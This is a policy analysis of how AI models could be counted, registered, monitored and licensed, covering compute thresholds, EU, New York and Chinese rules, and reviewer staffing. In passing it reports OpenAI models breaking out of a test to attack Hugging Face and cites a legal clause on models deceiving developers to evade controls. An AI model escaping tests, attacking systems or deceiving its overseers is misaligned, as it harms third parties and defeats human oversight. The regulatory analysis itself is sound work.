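The largest known training runs seem to have grown by less than 4.6 times a year since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Growth of 4.6 times a year would have produced a run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026. But Epoch AI's summary of key findings, updated in July 2026 or later, still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

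Either growth slowed or companies stopped revealing their largest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some support to the first explanation. It reports that companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments and more efficient training methods, and that experts did not consider Grok 4 much better than smaller rivals. But companies may still have kept large runs secret, and a public database can't show whether they did.

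The number of new notable models each year may also have stopped growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that draws on Epoch's database, lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. All major regions released fewer than the year before. Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in recording, since Epoch keeps adding older models and may take months to list the less prominent ones.

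### A steady number of different models

A regulator could also set a threshold that rises with the technology, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend.

The number stays steady because the largest run grows along with everything else. Let *T* be a year's total training compute and *M* the compute of the largest run. On the middle assumption of Kumar and Manning's fourth step, compute is spread evenly over sizes up to *M*. The models between size m and a slightly larger size m + dm then share T × dm / M, and since each uses m, there are T × dm / (M × m) of them. Adding these up from M/10 to M gives:

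number of models = (T / M) × ln 10 = 2.3 × T / M

If the largest run takes 16% of the total, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, *T* / *M* is about 6.3 and the formula gives about 15 models. If *T* and *M* both quadruple, the answer is the same, because it depends on how concentrated the industry is. The band would hold about five models if the largest run took half of all training compute, and about 46 if it took 5%.

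If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, even a model that sets the record falls out of the band after ln 10 / ln 4.6, or 1.5 years. A complete list of the models in the band would therefore have none in common with the list from two years before. Long-period comets are similar in that their total is steady although each comet soon disappears.

One company can also move the threshold for everyone. Before Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the band started at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok 3 raised its lower edge to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model the size of GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have been well inside the band in January 2025 and outside it in March, although it would have been just as capable and easy to misuse. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute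 scale or from its position relative to the largest.

### How often the leader changes

Which model is the most capable changes even faster. Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 leaders through June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The median leader held first place for about seven weeks, and the longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

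That is about seven changes a year. An official who looked up the leading model every three months would have the right name on file a little less than half the time, by the earlier calculation for evenly spaced checks.

Some of these changes mean little, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, below the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with uncertainty of several points on each score. Slightly different test results would have made it the eighteenth leader. Some changes were also between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, so the lead passed between companies less often than between models.

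A model can change while its name stays the same. Epoch has separate entries for the April, June and September 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the September version scored about three points higher than the other two. An inventory entry describing Gemini 2.5 Flash in April would have been outdated by the autumn.

### Retired models and models that stay

Most leading models are hosted, meaning that the company keeps the parameters on its own computers and customers send it questions over the internet. The company can retire a hosted model by shutting off access, which cuts off every customer at once.

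Retiring a model does not delete its parameters. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users had complained. An inventory of dangerous systems might therefore need to list a retired model until the company deletes its parameters.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw them. Meta could not withdraw its first Llama model after someone posted the parameters online in 2023, within about a week of the model's release to approved researchers. Old models may fall out of use as better ones appear, but each still exists as long as someone keeps a copy, so the removal rate can be close to zero.

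Open-weight models are in one way easier to list, because an entry for a published set of parameters never expires. But anyone can alter a copy, so the entry may not describe the versions in use. New versions are also appearing faster. Uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, although many are trivial variants or abandoned experiments.

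Open-weight models, which persist after release, are also not far behind the best hosted models. A 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reports that almost half of the models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP had downloadable parameters, but most of these were much smaller than the largest hosted models. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by an average of only four months. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can switch it off, but an open-weight model with the same ability may appear a few months later and remain available.

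### What a count leaves out

A public list cannot include a model that only its developer knows about. Companies test new models and use them in their own work before they announce them. Suppose developers finish 24 large models a year and announce each one four months later. At any moment, eight would be missing from even the most careful public list. These would be the newest models, and probably among the most capable. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview before its partners did, and Mozilla and other partners were using it to find security flaws before the public could use it.

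When a company reveals a model but not its training compute, observers don't know whether the model belongs on a list defined by a compute threshold. Developers released about 70 notable base models in 2023, and Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of them. Many of its figures are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, an estimate marked "confident" is accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of 30.

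Lists of notable models also omit many models below the largest sizes. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an early search from 2024, found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324. Only 156 of these counted as notable, so a list of notable models would have included less than half of the models above that threshold.

A complete list of AI models can still be wrong about what they can do. After a model's release, people find ways to improve its results, such as giving it better instructions, more time to reason, or software that lets it test its own work. Mozilla's search system, for example, got more out of Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's first search of Firefox had. The model's parameters had not changed, so an assessment based on the first search would have understated its ability.

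### Why compute thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, according to published estimates cited by Epoch AI. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years at the slow rate, or about 7 × 10²² at the fast rate. At these rates, a tenfold reduction takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

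As a fixed threshold gets older, it therefore captures more and more models that are no longer unusual, which is why the forecasts rise into the hundreds. It also begins to miss models as capable as those it was designed to catch. Lowering the threshold would include these, but also many more ordinary models.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, may be an example. It scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, almost the same as the 150.0 of GPT-5, the leading model in August 2025. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, which is about a seventh as much and just under the European threshold.

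The comparison is uncertain, because Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative and its V4-Pro figure only likely. V4-Pro could easily be above the threshold, since the estimate is 3% below it and may be wrong by a factor of ten. Distillation could produce similar cases, because the smaller model benefits from computing that someone else used to train the larger one.

A moving threshold does not solve this problem. The threshold rises as the largest training run grows, while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability falls. Models with a worrying level of skill at designing weapons, for example, will drop below a moving threshold sooner than below a fixed one.

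### Makers are easier to count

There are far fewer developers of large models than models, and the list of developers changes more slowly. The 33 models Epoch counted came from 12 developers, and Google made six of them. A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, which is more than most companies and nearly all universities can afford.

AI chips are also concentrated in a few companies. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). An inspector who could not see a training run might still find out who had bought or rented enough chips for one.

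Kumar and Manning's third step shows how compute limits the number of developers. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most 20 can. Kumar and Manning expect the largest run's share to fall as more companies join, so the number of developers may grow, though it starts small enough to list them all on one page.

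Epoch already searches this way. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies it knew had enough hardware, then looked for others among the top scores on public tests. For a similar reason, governments register the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens rather than try to list every altered strain.

The list of makers needs updating. Alibaba was not among the 12 developers in mid-2025, but in September it released Qwen3-Max, which took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch's speculative estimate. As training becomes more efficient, companies that could never afford a run of that size will be able to build models as capable as today's large ones.

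Counting makers also works only for those who train models from scratch. The people who made more than 500 variants of R1 in a week did not need a large data centre, because DeepSeek had already done the expensive training. Someone with a few rented chips can fine-tune a small open-weight model in an afternoon, and neither TSMC's sales records nor a list of the world's largest data centres would reveal the new model.

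## Registering, notifying, licensing and monitoring AI models

Nobody can list every fine-tuned copy of an AI model, so most AI laws focus on the companies that train the largest models or on services open to the public. Notification, registration, monitoring and licensing apply at different times and affect an inventory differently.

| Instrument | Where it exists | When the developer must act | What it does for an inventory |
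| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | European Union | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold | Raises the share of new models known from the start |
| Registration | New York (makers), China (services) | Before operating a model or offering a service | Lists whoever is responsible |
| Monitoring | California, New York, Illinois | At release, after an incident, every quarter | Keeps entries up to date |
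| Licensing | Not in the United States or the EU | Before training or release | Can slow arrivals as well as list them |

### Two weeks' notice in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will.

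The second date matters because developers plan large training runs in advance. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will last 90 days at a steady speed. The model crosses the threshold on day 30, so a notice period counted from that day ends on day 44. But the company could calculate the total from the number of parameters and tokens before training started. If it settled the plan 30 days before the run, the notice is due 16 days before training begins.

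If every developer complied, the Commission's files would be nearly complete. Kumar and Manning expect 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028. If each developer waited two weeks after crossing the threshold to notify the Commission, about two models (48 × 2 / 52) would be missing at any moment.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it about the model, or when the model is below the threshold but meets other criteria. This could include a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated training compute is 3% below the threshold. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

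Most modified copies of a model fall outside the EU's rules for model providers. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a chatbot to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute than that.

The United States briefly had a similar rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

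### The missing list and the first requests for information

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Searches in late 2026 found no such list from the Commission, though one may exist. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release from July 2026, announces a list of more than 180 organisations that have signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but does not mention a list of models.

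On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement"), it can demand documents, test models, impose fines and require a company to withdraw a model.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

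Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went out on 24 August. His date is probably the better one, because he is a lawyer who represents such companies before the AI Office. He also says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the AI Office knows who at least some of them are, whether or not it has published a list.

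The second set of requests is less encouraging, because more than 30 companies known to officials had not published a summary a year after the duty to do so began. Some may not yet have been obliged to, since the Act gives companies two more years to comply for models released before August 2025. The requests also do not show how many developers the AI Office does not know about.

Even a complete list of models would not tell officials about much of what the models do. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Having every OpenAI model on file would not necessarily have alerted the Commission any sooner.

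### New York's register of makers

New York opened an online portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January. DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, will run the register.

The register lists companies, which do not have to name their models. A developer must file a statement with its names, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contact people. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owner, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A company that releases ten models in two years may therefore file the same statement as one that releases none.

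This makes the register much easier to keep complete. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and according to the two forecasts in the previous section, there will be about 24 to 30 of these by the start of 2027. Even if each came from a different company, the register would need only about 30 entries. It will need far fewer, because a few companies make most of the large models and only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to register.

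A developer below that revenue limit still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. But it will not be on the register, so DIGIT has to learn that it exists some other way. A start-up with a lot of investment and few customers could be in this position.

The Act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the text gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a statement that is complete and true. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. DIGIT will publish the names of the companies that have filed, and for a large company the embarrassment of being missing from that list might be worse than the fine.

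### China's register of services

In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must file the service with the authorities. If an app only calls a model that another company has already filed, its maker registers the app with a local office instead.

The latest totals come from a notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the earlier totals in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

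| 2026 | Services filed | Apps registered | Total services | Total apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies filed 377 services in these six months, or about two a day. New filings rose only slightly from one period to the next, while new registrations of apps built on somebody else's model more than tripled, so a single national list would soon consist mostly of apps.

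AI models and the apps that use them are on separate lists, and a labelling rule connects the two. An app must display the name of the model it uses, along with a filing or registration number. If officials discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, they could use these labels to find the apps that depend on it.

The totals are cumulative, and the notices do not count services that have closed, so they can't show how many are still running. The notices may also miss changes. The latest one lists altered filing details for one of more than 1,100 services over two months. Developers usually update their models far more often than that, so either most updates do not require a new entry or companies do not report them.

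China's register also differs from a list of frontier models because it covers public services. It includes many modest chatbots but would omit a very powerful model that a company used only for its own research.

### Proposals to list the models themselves

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), Elliot McKernon and colleagues proposed a national register of frontier models. Developers would enter each model's architecture, size, training data and compute, and safety test results. The proposal relies less on fines than on a rule that other businesses may use only registered models.

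Under that rule, customers would help find unregistered models. A developer that stayed off the register would lose sales, and a bank that wanted to buy its model would notice the missing entry. Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals uses the same incentive. The incentive would have little effect on models that a company keeps for itself or that people can download for free.

New York adopted a register that does not list individual models. Since August 2025, companies have had to notify the EU of individual models, but no rule requires customers to check whether a developer has done so.

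Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go further and propose registering AI agents, with each entry tied to a person or company legally responsible for what the agent does. Organisations would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. One of their reasons is that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is responsible for the harm it causes.

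Agents would be the hardest AI systems to list, because a program can start another in seconds. Blycha and colleagues count each copy an agent makes of itself as another agent. If each of 1,000 agents starts one helper an hour and each helper runs for ten minutes, 24,000 helpers run in a day, although only about 170 exist at once. No official could review them all, so registration would have to be automatic. Even then, the useful part of each entry would be the owner's name.

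### Reports after registration

A register of makers is more useful when the makers have to keep reporting. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to the payments news site The Paypers.

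New York amended its RAISE Act to align more closely with California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she objected that it placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

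The text that the New York State Senate has published shows what the state will learn, and when:

- When a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, it must publish the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
- After a critical safety incident, the developer has 72 hours to tell DIGIT. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
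- Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally.

The release reports come close to a running inventory of models. But each developer decides in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification. One company might report every monthly update while another reports only new training runs, so adding up their reports would not give a meaningful total.

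The quarterly summaries cover models that the public has not seen. DIGIT's parent department wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a company starts using a model at a random point in a quarter, the quarter ends 1.5 months later on average, and the summary can take up to another month. In the earlier example of 24 new models a year, eight were missing from public lists at any time. If summaries arrive at the deadline, the average delay is 2.5 months, and DIGIT would not yet have heard about five of the eight. It might not learn the names of the other three, because the law requires a summary of risks, not a list of models.

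The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of it covers only cases where someone is killed or injured, or where a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and began during a test of hacking ability, so a developer could argue that a similar event did not have to be reported.

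With a high reporting threshold, an office with few staff can read ten serious reports more carefully than it could read 10,000 trivial ones. But near misses are usually more common than disasters and so provide more to learn from, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of them.

The public will see little of what DIGIT receives. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and DIGIT's annual reports, which will give anonymous, combined figures, do not begin until 2028. Prosecutors can still use published frameworks, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled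 the public about safety.

### The case for a licence

All of these rules let a developer go ahead, and supporters of licensing think that acting afterwards is too late for the worst dangers. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that the law can let a chemical plant operate and deal with accidents afterwards because insurance and courts can compensate the victims of an explosion. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe, so the article concludes that the only useful protection would be independent testing before deployment, with a legal power to block it.

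In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue the licences, but Congress did not pass their plan.

No American law requires a licence for a frontier model. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have required official approval for each release. The amended Act has no such ban. The EU does not require prior approval either, but the AI Office can order a model off the market after its release.

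China comes closest to licensing AI. A service has to complete a filing before it opens to the public, and officials can delay the filing if they are not satisfied with the service's safety assessment. In practice this works much like a licence to release a service, though not to train a model. Political content has been one of the officials' main concerns.

Some American proposals would add parts of a licensing system. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. The government would license independent organisations to assess developers, rather than license the models. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligence".

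Senators from both parties have discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies could challenge such a block in federal court. The commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions, and could send in government auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill of this kind. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes Congress more likely to pass such a bill, but does not make Trump more likely to sign it.

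Licensing is the only one of the four instruments that can directly lower the rate at which new models arrive. It also produces a complete list of the models that arrive lawfully. How much it would slow arrivals would depend on how often officials refused licenses. When Congress gave the EPA a similar duty for new chemicals, the agency blocked very few, but most of its reviews ran late.

The timing of a licence also makes a large difference. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to stop them. A licence to train would come early enough. Officials could check the developer's security and testing plans, but they could only estimate what the model would be able to do, because it would not exist yet. A two-stage licence would cover both training and release, but it would require two reviews.

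Officials would also need a standard to apply. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe and would rather apply existing laws to each industry. He finds it more practical to require tests of internal models before companies use them to build successors than to pause self-improving AI, which nobody has defined clearly. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Notification and registration largely avoid this problem, because officials can count a model without judging whether it is safe.

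### How many reviewers it would take

If the law uses a moving threshold, it would cover about 15 new models a year, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast. If each model takes one reviewer four months, the reviews would require 60 reviewer-months a year, or five reviewers working full-time with no time off.

That covers a single review of each model. A record-setting model stays above the moving threshold for about a year and a half, while one that barely qualifies drops below it almost at once. The average stay is therefore about nine months, and about 11 models are above the threshold at any time. If reviewers spend a month on each of these models every six months, to catch updates and new ways of using it, they need another 22 reviewer-months a year, which brings the office to seven people.

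A fixed threshold requires far more staff over time. With 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, first reviews alone would take 16 reviewers. By the end of that year there would be about 165 such models, and if all were still in use, re-checking each one twice a year would take another 27 or 28 reviewers. Most of the staff would be working on old models, many no longer remarkable.

Money would not be the main obstacle. If each reviewer cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the office of seven would cost less than $2 million a year and the office of 44 about $11 million. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, including computer systems, according to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Large developers will pay DIGIT's running costs in proportional shares, so its income can grow with its duties.

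It may be harder to find people who can do the work, since AI companies want to hire them too. DIGIT made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other department staff were already working on the law. If an office needed five reviewers to handle 15 models a year but had only three, it could complete nine reviews a year, and 12 models would be waiting after two years. Those 12 would already be on sale under a notification rule. Under a licensing rule they would be held back, and their developers would probably complain to elected officials.

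The speed of each review matters as well as the number of staff. A reviewer working alone takes four months to review a model, and the leading model typically changes twice in that time. Four reviewers could finish in one month with the same total effort if they can divide the tests between them.

### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up shaping the rules. A large developer can afford a compliance department and may welcome a licence that keeps smaller rivals out. The risk grows with officials' discretion, because lobbyists have far more to gain from influencing a decision to approve or block a product worth billions than from influencing a list of company names. Independent assessors do not remove the problem if developers choose and pay them, since an assessor who is too strict may lose customers. A regulator could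 assign the assessors itself and publish its criteria and the reasons for its decisions.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection while thresholds are high, because a company that can pay for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP can also pay someone to write a release report. New York applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But runs above a fixed threshold get cheaper every year, so the rules will gradually reach smaller companies unless legislators raise the threshold. Developers also face three different sets of state rules in 2027, and some of the senators' proposals would replace part of these rules with a national standard.

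Developers who ignore the law or are based abroad are harder to regulate. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, and New York's apply to models that operate in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. These rules therefore cover foreign companies that want European or American customers, but not those that want neither.

An authority therefore has to search for models as well as wait for filings. Suppose 48 models arrive in a year and developers report 90% of them, leaving about five unreported. If officials take six months on average to discover each one, two or three are unknown at any time. If they never search, the number of unknown models grows by about five a year. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, who may know about a secret model long before outsiders could.

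The definitions leave a gap for open-weight models. New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing. On a plain reading, a hobbyist who downloads such a model and removes its safeguards has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, and so does not have to report anything. Ordering a model's withdrawal does not help once thousands of people have copies.

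The last chance to act on an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the parameters. A reviewer at that stage would have to test the model as criminals might later alter it, for example by fine-tuning a copy to remove its refusals. Supporters of open weights can reply that this standard is impossible to meet, because nobody can test every alteration, and that outside researchers find many flaws only when they have the parameters. Strict control in one country might also achieve little, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the most capable models. A four-month review could end just as a foreign developer released an equivalent for anyone to download.

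Trade secrets can justify keeping some details from the public, but not from the authority. New York lets a developer redact its published documents if it describes what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keeps the full version for five years. The EU's list has a similar exception. Secrecy should do less damage here than it did to the chemical inventories, because a company that sells a model has already made the model's name public. Trade secrets are therefore a poor reason not to publish a list of the names of released models.

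The most practical worry is that companies will file reports that nobody reads. The American chemical inventory shows how easily a list can fill with entries that no official has checked for decades. To reduce this risk, New York requires DIGIT to review every incident report from a developer. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and run its own tests of advanced systems.

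DIGIT's first annual report, in 2028, will give combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report would be more informative if it also counted the frameworks that officials sent back for changes, the models they asked to have retested and the unregistered developers they found themselves. If all three counts were zero, either every developer had complied fully or DIGIT had collected documents without scrutinising them.
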